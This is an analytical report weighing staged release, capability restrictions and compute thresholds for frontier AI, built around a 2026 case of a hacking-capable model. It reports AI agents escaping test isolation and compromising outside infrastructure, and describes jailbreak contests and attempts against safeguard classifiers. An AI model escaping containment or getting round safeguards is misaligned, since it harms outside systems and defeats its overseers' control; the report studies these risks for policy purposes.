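In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged its new Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a "head start" for defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software also got access.

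| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, once they meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, to Claude Fable 5; selected users, to Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody, to either new model, after a US government order |
| 1 September | The public, to Fable 5.1; vetted partners, to Mythos 5.1 |

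Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block dangerous uses. The public therefore waited 63 days for a model of this class, and the strongest hacking abilities stayed restricted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) shows that this division was still in place in September.

Anthropic had said that before a general release it would need safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. A week later, Anthropic declared its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

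Anthropic had been testing the safeguards for weeks, so it may simply have finished in time. An outside contest with more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting round the safeguards across a wide range of requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. A complete universal jailbreak might have stopped the release, but outsiders can't tell what lesser finding would have stopped it, because the condition didn't give a figure for "reliably".

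The condition concerned the safeguards, which Anthropic could have tested without giving any partner access. It did not require anyone to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Glasswing gave defenders time and showed how slowly they repaired software, but its partners were defending their own systems, so their conduct was poor evidence of what criminals would do.

Three days after the general release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws other public models could also find. It objected that the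 same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reinstated access, at first restoring Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model on its own computers. But if the government hasn't published a test for issuing an order, developers can't know in advance what will trigger one.

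### What the restriction kept from attackers

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both skills. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

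The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026), so defenders were searching much harder. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

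This matters for the efficiency requirement because, if the money was the main reason defenders found the flaws, they could have found many of them with models already on sale, and Anthropic could have funded that search without restricting the release. The stronger case for the restriction is that it kept a large advance in exploit writing away from attackers.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Nobody has published a total for the partners' repairs, many of which they make privately.

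Figures are much better for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures for reports and repairs.

| Open-source software only | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
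| Patched, meaning a repair is available | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

A candidate is any crash Claude produced or flaw it suspected, before a person has checked it. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94 per cent of them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this check, so some of those may be false alarms. Users also may not have installed the available patches.

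The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 repairs, 15 of them new since September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted the flaws that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked this count against a larger total and explains that the larger one includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. That total was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It rose by 208, to 629, in the two months when VulnCheck counted 15 new repairs, so the ledger is a poor guide to the pace of repairs.

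Even at the higher rate of 208 repairs every two months, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November. If half of those reports were false alarms or duplicates, they would still need well over a year. Lengthening the restricted stage by a few months would not have cleared this backlog, though paying more people to check and repair flaws might have reduced it.

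### What staging costs

The delay kept a more capable model from the public for 63 days. Anthropic says Fable 5 took one day to make a change to a very large codebase for the payments company Stripe that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Nobody has added up such benefits across all users. Some of the delay might have happened without staging, because Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity even when it launched Fable 5.

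Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost. The $100 million in credits is an upper limit on that part of the programme at the price customers would pay, and providing the service probably cost the company less.

Access was also unequal. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". A small bank had reason to fear the same attackers as JPMorganChase but had to wait for the tools. The June expansion reduced the inequality but did not remove it. It covered organisations in more than 15 countries, including water, power and health care providers. Independent researchers had a related complaint. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who objects that outsiders could not evaluate the model. AISI did get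 to test it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models.

The remaining cost is the work of dealing with what the model finds. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to design repairs. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl later received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that its maintainer had analysed, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Of those that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

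Total cost should include the maintainers' work even though Anthropic doesn't pay for it. But maintainers would have to repair genuine flaws no matter who found them, so only the burdens of handling false alarms and rushing repairs are clearly costs of the programme.

### How long a stage can keep a capability scarce

A restricted release limits access to an ability only until someone else offers it. Competing *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to control. Their developers can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

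In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the release of the first public closed model with an equal score and the release of the open-weight model's parameters. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached that score, and no open-weight model had improved on it.

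Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

Raschka's method excludes closed models that the public can't use, so it doesn't start counting when a restricted stage begins. For Mythos Preview, the count should start on 7 April. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger, and Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's underlying model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on 4 November, 211 days after the restricted launch. In general ability, the restricted stage could therefore have kept this class of model scarce for about seven months at most.

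Hacking ability may take longer to spread. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, whereas earlier models had been six to ten months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that a later model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind.

AISI compared against Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump to Mythos Preview. If the Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and open-weight models keep following the old trend four to seven months behind, they would match its exploit writing 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. With Epoch AI's full interval of 3 to 13 months for the jump, the range becomes 7 to 20 months. Faster progress would shorten this, and a closed rival could match it sooner. In June, Anthropic expected many other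 companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Attackers can do damage with a model weaker than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. Because a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, giving defenders a head start is useful only if users install the fix in time.

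### Harm before release

Staging begins when a developer first gives outsiders access, so it does not protect against harm during training, internal use or testing. In several incidents in 2026, models under test entered real outside systems. A developer needs separate precautions before release, such as isolating test computers from the internet. Intruders can also get round the limit on access. VKTR links to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch.

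### Measured figures, bounds and unknowns

| Question | Best available answer | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between restricted and general release | 63 days | Measured |
| Open-source flaws reported and patched by 2 November | 5,087 reported, 629 patched | Measured, with some false alarms among the reports |
| Open-weight lag in general ability | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, about four months on average in 2026 | Measured on different indexes |
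| Cost of usage credits | $100 million | Upper bound |
| Time before an open-weight model matched this class in general ability | About seven months from April | Upper bound |
| Time before one matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits | 7 to 20 months from April | Conditional range, if past trends continue |
| Delayed benefits, lost revenue and maintainers' labour | | Unknown |
| Serious flaws that partners repaired privately | | Unknown |
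| Attacks that the restricted stage prevented | | Unknown |

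## Capability restrictions on frontier AI: cost and protection

A *capability restriction* removes or blocks one dangerous ability, such as writing exploits, and leaves the rest of the model available. Staged deployment instead limits who can use the model. A developer can restrict a capability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, removing an ability the model has already learned, or blocking dangerous requests and answers while people use the model.

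Each method removes something useful along with the dangerous ability. Only some of the methods keep working after the developer publishes the model's weights.

| Restriction | What else users lose | Effect after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Harmless knowledge from the same documents | Lasts until someone retrains the model on enough of the missing material |
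| Removal after training | Some related skills | Fades quickly with further training |
| Blocking in use | Answers to harmless requests that look dangerous | None, because the block is not part of the weights |

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. The paper used biology that is harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon.

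Their filter works in two steps. A program first searches every training document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 texts on the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to sort text, then checks the rest. Running it took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation used to train the main model.

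O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list had flagged, 8.42 per cent of the main training data. A milder filter used the classifier in the last stage of training, which took more computation but kept more harmless text, reducing the share dropped at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

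The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a standard set of multiple-choice questions, but always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading and dozens of subjects outside biology, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

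O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter's protection would last after the weights were published by training the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards withstood. Anyone able to do that much retraining could probably afford more. Finding good text may be harder, since the harmless questions and documents used in the study cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering therefore makes it more expensive, but not impossible, to acquire a dangerous ability from published weights.

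The filtered models in the experiment could still use dangerous information that a user gave them. They were also small. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 400 times as many parameters, and nobody knows whether a model of that size could work out missing facts from related ones.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking seems to fall in between, because it draws on both specific facts about security and ordinary programming skill, which a developer wants to keep.

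Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 already knew.

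Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to write a working exploit for each flaw. The table gives the results, including two comparison scores from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 per cent |
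| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3. An attacker also needs only one working exploit. If real flaws were like the test tasks and each result were independent, an attacker who tried two flaws would succeed at least once 96 per cent of the time with the released model, compared with 99 per cent without the cuts.

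Whether the cuts count as a precaution depends on the protection target. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's model without the cuts but scored below it with them, so Moonshot met its target on this comparison. If the target is to keep criminals from getting a model that is good at writing exploits, the cuts do not meet it, however small their downsides. They would then resemble the warning label in the pesticide case.

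Even returning to K3's level would not have met the stricter target. British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, and NIST, the US standards institute, reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

K3.1 Pro is still strong at coding after the capability cuts. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. To learn how much the cuts affected ordinary users, Moonshot would have to compare the versions with and without the cuts on everyday coding as well as on exploits.

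### Removal after training

A developer can try to remove an ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One of the best available methods, *circuit breaking*, trains the model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing, while it processes harmless material as before.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model and compared it with filtering. Circuit breaking had a similarly small effect on general skills and lowered multiple-choice scores on the dangerous subject even further. Unlike filtering, it also made the model worse at using dangerous information that a user supplied.

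The restriction quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that downloaded such a model and adapted it to its own documents could unintentionally restore the dangerous ability. A common explanation is that the training used to restrict a model suppresses an ability superficially without removing it.

Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best overall protection, though no combination withstood every attack. Teaching the model false biology failed and often raised its scores on the dangerous subject. Removing a capability after training is therefore most useful alongside other safeguards for a model that stays on the developer's computers, where outsiders can't freely retrain it.

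### Blocking requests and answers

Developers that keep their weights private can leave an ability in the model and check how people use it. Anthropic calls its system for checking use *constitutional classifiers*, because the classifiers learn from examples based on a written list of what to allow and block. In these studies, the list covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

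Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that uses less compute. A simple check based on the model's internal signals screens all traffic, and only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent goes to a separate, more compute-intensive classifier.

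| | Older design | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7 per cent of what the model itself uses | 3.5 per cent of what the older design uses |
| Refusals | 0.38 per cent in 2025, 0.073 per cent in the 2026 comparison | 0.05 per cent |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The two computation figures are easy to confuse because they are percentages of different things. If the older design still added 23.7 per cent to running costs, the new system would add less than 1 per cent.

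In the 2026 comparison, the newer design refused 0.05 per cent of requests and the older design refused 0.073 per cent. This fall is smaller than the almost eightfold one found by comparing 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. The figures include requests that the system was right to refuse, so wrong refusals make up at most 0.05 per cent of requests, or one in 2,000.

To measure protection, Anthropic invited people to look for a way to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a method that made the 2026 system answer all eight.

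That is good evidence of strong protection but only weak evidence of an improvement over the older design. At the older design's rate, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The tests are also better evidence of protection against amateurs than against well-funded groups. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though with a lot of effort.

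Attackers who get past the safeguards may still receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older design. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and to 32.3 per cent with the other.

### Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic used classifiers for hacking and biology in Fable 5. When a request triggers them, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, which is a milder response than refusal. Anthropic reported only an average rate for this, less than 5 per cent of sessions, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

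This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent above, because one session can contain many requests. If every session had twenty requests and each affected session had one that triggered the safeguards, the safeguards would affect up to 0.25 per cent of requests, five times the rate for the weapons classifiers. A higher rate is unsurprising, because far more people have innocent reasons to ask about computer security than about nerve agents.

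An average also doesn't show which users are most affected. An average of 5 per cent could mean that one user in twenty triggers the safeguards in every session and the others never do. Anthropic tells people doing routine security work, on its help page, to expect high rates of fallback, and says that a large fraction of biology queries with both harmless and harmful uses may also go to the weaker model. According to Silicon Canals, the affected biology queries included ordinary questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer.

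The safeguards against hacking seem to work as intended. Anthropic reports in its system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performs much like Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, its counterpart for selected users, scores far higher. The protection is therefore roughly the gap between the two models, as long as nobody gets round the classifiers. The safeguards do not protect against anything that Opus 4.8 can already do.

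How much users lose depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it would have kept the model from the public, everybody would have used Opus 4.8 for everything, so a user who gets Opus 4.8 for one request in four hundred has lost nothing. Compared with a release without safeguards, a biologist loses the better answer each time Opus 4.8 responds instead.

Anthropic made another restriction more burdensome than necessary by hiding it. Fable 5 gave weaker help with research on advanced AI without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed this only in the model's 319-page system card and reversed the policy after a backlash. Without a notice, users who could have switched to another model may instead rely on a poor answer or waste days looking for the mistake.

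Restrictions also make it harder for outside researchers to measure a model's capabilities. Fable 5 passed 22.0 per cent of the tasks in one independent evaluation, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0 per cent. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that such a score cannot show what the underlying model can do, and that it may change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. This makes it harder for a regulator to check whether a restriction is still needed.

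### What defenders lose

Security teams also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair. A restriction that stops a model from writing exploits therefore denies that ability to defenders as well as attackers. Moonshot makes this point in defence of open access, citing teams that check old software rarely reviewed for security.

With published weights, defenders may even lose more than attackers. A criminal group that expects to profit from an exploit has a reason to pay for retraining, while a hospital's IT department probably doesn't. But releasing the ability to everyone creates what AISI, according to The Decoder, describes as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

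Developers who block an ability during use can still offer it to some people, because it remains in the model. Anthropic gives approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences a version with fewer restrictions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). This reduces the loss but leaves out defenders who have not applied or do not qualify. For filtered models that stay private, O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting trusted users to a database of the missing facts, since the models can use information they are given. That should work better for biology than for hacking, which depends more on practice than on looking things up.

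Developers can also combine methods to reduce false alarms. Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that requests to Opus 5 fall back to the weaker model less often than requests to Fable 5. A model that is less capable of dangerous tasks can have more lenient classifiers.

In Steel's terms, the loss to defenders is normally a cost, but it could also make a restriction fail the consistency test. This could happen if the version of the precautionary principle in use applies to any plausible mechanism for a catastrophic cyberattack, and attackers already have another equally good model. A restriction that stops a power company from finding its own flaws could then plausibly lead to the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, so the same version of the principle would recommend against the restriction even if it cost the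 developer nothing. An exception for the power company would remove the problem, provided the company received access in time.

### Costs and protection by kind of evidence

| Evidence | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Measured or closely estimated | 0.83 per cent of training computation for the filter's classifier; 23.7 per cent more running computation for the 2025 classifiers | Exploit score of 81.0 instead of 90.5 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro; one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the 2026 classifiers |
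| Bound | Wrong refusals in at most 0.05 per cent of requests for the 2026 classifiers; fallback in less than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions | Resistance to at least 10,000 steps of retraining in small filtered models |
| Unknown | Harmless skills that a frontier model loses through filtering; flaws that defenders fail to find; share of Fable 5 users affected | Whether filtering works as well in frontier models; attacks that any of these restrictions prevented |

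## Ranking the three AI measures

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of AI safety measures under Steel's efficiency requirement, so the ranking below is original. It applies the requirement to the evidence on compute thresholds, staged deployment and capability restrictions.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act against the possibility of human extinction from AI, because the precautionary principle now extends beyond the environment to public health and technology. They distinguish cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis, and note that Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, accepts precaution against catastrophes of unknown probability and wants regulators to choose "the least costly means of achieving their ends." This is very close to Steel's requirement, but Druzin and colleagues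 do not compare particular means.

### The dispute over precaution in AI policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of precaution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events, as car insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players do. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already concluded in a book that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of AI risk.

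*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) answers an earlier version of this argument. Tokson thinks people can estimate the risk in parts, such as the chance that developers build an AI more capable than humans and the chance that it pursues the wrong goals, and then multiply the parts together. But the errors multiply too. If each of three estimates could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 27. Tokson also recommends maximin, which requires no probability estimates and which he thinks favours regulating AI now. But several regulations might prevent the same worst outcome at very different costs, and maximin gives no reason to prefer the least costly.

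Both sides accept that nobody has a precise probability, and Steel's approach starts from there. It requires only a plausible mechanism, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that "The risk of bioweapons is real." They disagree about the remedy, though, and would rather control dangerous materials and equipment, because those defences work whether or not an attacker has used AI.

Their point about costs is a more serious problem for the efficiency requirement. They argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a policy makes AI less available. A ranking by cost is therefore most secure when it holds no matter how much those benefits are worth, and a few of the rankings below meet that condition.

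Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, takes a middle position. He compares the expected cost of wrongly stopping a technology with that of wrongly allowing it. If one is much larger, the regulator should act at once; otherwise it should wait and monitor, for example through a trial limited in time and scale. This is close to staged deployment. But expected costs depend on probabilities. Kaivanto also takes "cost-effective" to mean that benefits exceed costs, so his method is for deciding whether to act. Steel's requirement applies after that decision.

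### The version and its scope

Under the version of the precautionary principle used here, the government significantly restricts a frontier model's development or release if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the model could cause a catastrophe. The mechanisms considered are help with a biological weapon, attacks on systems such as power and water, and a model causing harm on its own.

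The knowledge condition does not require a catastrophe to have happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms. Part of the last mechanism, escape from a test, has already been reported, though the incident was far from a catastrophe. LawAI (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

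In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the problem that the precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge one model release or a whole series of them, and the two can lead to opposite decisions. One slightly better model may add so little risk that the principle allows it, or even favours it for its benefits, but a long series of such models may add up to a serious danger.

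Steel's knowledge condition helps a little, because a plausible mechanism is enough to trigger it, however small the added probability. But a developer can still argue that its model adds no danger if a rival already offers an equally good one. A regulator can prevent this argument by setting a target for every model with a given ability, instead of assessing how much danger each release adds to the last.

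### Checking each measure for consistency

It is hard to see how a compute threshold could cause a catastrophe, so it passes the consistency test. But reporting duties barely restrict a model's development or release, so this version recommends a threshold only if crossing it triggers something stricter.

Staged deployment could leave a power company without the best tool for finding its own flaws while attackers use one nearly as good. This worry is realistic, since Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned Firefox's security fixes into exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Staging passes if operators of critical systems are among the first to get access, and may fail if they have to wait. Capability restrictions need the same exception for defenders.

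Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to removing dangerous abilities from models. They class it as *nonproliferation*, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, and think it makes the risks worse in the long run because society comes to depend on a single barrier and neglects its other defences. In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that one breakthrough in cheap training could break the barrier.

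On this objection, a restriction would be inconsistent if neglecting other defences could plausibly end in catastrophe. But a government can keep weapons biology out of a model and also screen orders for synthetic DNA, so the objection is weak unless the government relies on a restriction alone. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could help defenders by giving them time to prepare.

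### Three targets

No single target covers all three mechanisms, so the comparison uses three.

- **Hosted misuse.** Members of the public cannot get reliable help with a catastrophic attack from a model that runs on its developer's computers.
- **Published weights.** People who download a model cannot get that help either, even after a stated amount of retraining.
- **Harm before release.** A model in training, testing or internal use cannot damage anything outside its developer's systems.

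Each needs a test that inspectors can apply. For hosted misuse, the test could be that outside experts fail to find a universal jailbreak in 1,500 hours. The best system has already passed such a test, which makes that figure convenient. A real regulator should set the number before seeing any results.

| Measure | Hosted misuse | Published weights | Harm before release | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
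| Compute threshold with reporting duties | Does not meet | Does not meet | Partly | About $2 million a year for California's government; developers' costs unknown |
| Staged deployment | Partly | Partly, until publication | Does not meet | 63 days' delay and up to $100 million in credits in the Mythos case |
| Blocking in use | Meets for weapons, partly for hacking | Does not meet | Does not meet | For weapons, about 1 per cent more running computation and at most 1 in 2,000 requests wrongly refused; for Fable 5, fallback in under 5 per cent of sessions |
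| Filtering the training data | Partly | Partly for biology, does not meet for hacking | Does not meet | 0.83 per cent of training computation; loss of harmless skills unknown |
| Removal after training | Partly | Does not meet | Does not meet | Small loss of general skills in one experiment |
| Keeping the weights private | Does not meet | Meets, for developers the law can reach | Does not meet | Lost benefits of open models, unknown |

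Keeping the weights private is a strict form of staged deployment in which the developer never reaches the last stage. The table includes it because it is the obvious way to prevent misuse of published weights.

The threshold is rated "partly" in the last column because its duties can begin during training, before any outsider uses the model. But reporting duties can fail even after an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about what the duty covers.

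### Rankings that hold in every scenario

For weapons, blocking meets the hosted-misuse target. A company could also meet it by withholding the whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Blocking sacrifices less if an older model answers the blocked requests. Suppose a user sends 1,000 requests and the safeguards block five. The new model then answers 995 and the older one answers five, whereas the older one would answer all 1,000 if the company withheld the new model. The user does at least as well with blocking on every request, however much the new model's answers are worth.

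The developer has to run the classifiers, so this is scenario dominance only if the new model is worth more to its users than about 1 per cent of its running costs. A developer would be very unlikely to release a model that didn't meet this condition. The ranking also assumes that both options give defenders the same access.

Blocking alone is also more efficient than blocking combined with a restricted stage, because the stage adds delay and blocking already meets the target. Among blocking systems, Anthropic's 2026 classifiers use less computation than the older design and refuse fewer requests, so they rank first whether computation or refusals matter more.

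Staging is still useful when a company's safeguards are unfinished. The company then has no blocking measure that qualifies, and a restricted stage is the less costly way to keep the model from the public. The ranking reverses once the safeguards pass the test.

### Hacking needs a judgement about robustness

For hacking, it is unclear whether the safeguards pass. The long outside contest on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. A regulator who relies on the contest, the longer of the two tests, can count blocking as qualifying and rank it first, while one who gives more weight to the institute's finding would keep the model in a restricted stage.

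Scenario dominance cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about protection. The regulator can instead ask which choice would remain acceptable after a larger mistake. If the safeguards fail after general release, the developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but an attacker may already have written and sold an exploit. If the stage turns out to be unnecessary, the public will have waited a couple of months for a better model.

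A short restricted stage followed by blocking is the more robust choice when a model is much better at hacking than anything the public already has. The delay is harder to justify when the model is only slightly better, because attackers would gain little if the safeguards failed. No formula determines how much better a model must be to justify the delay.

### Rankings nobody can make yet

For published weights, the choice in biology is between filtering the training data and keeping the weights private. Users would probably lose less with filtering, because they would give up part of one subject instead of the whole downloadable model. But experiments have shown lasting protection only in small models. Filtering is the efficient choice if it also works in frontier models, but if it fails there, it does not qualify, however little users would lose.

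After Moonshot's cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro could still solve 81 per cent of exploit tasks, so for hacking, keeping the weights private is the only measure in the table that qualifies, and only where the law applies. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound a Chinese company like Moonshot. No national measure would meet a target of preventing anyone, anywhere, from downloading such a model.

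None of the measures in the table meets the target for harm before release, so the efficiency requirement does not favour the cheapest partial measure. The regulator has to look for another measure or openly lower the target.

### Packages

A compute threshold is most useful when combined with other measures, because it can exempt models that are unlikely to be dangerous from more expensive duties. If the threshold covers every dangerous model, requiring blocking only for models above it gives the same protection as requiring it for all models, and costs no more.

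| Package | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| Threshold, then blocking | Meets the hosted-misuse target for weapons, if no dangerous model falls below the threshold |
| Threshold, restricted stage with access for defenders, then blocking | The more robust choice for hacking in hosted models |
| Threshold, filtering, and private weights until retraining tests are complete | Meets the published-weights target for biology if filtering works at the frontier |
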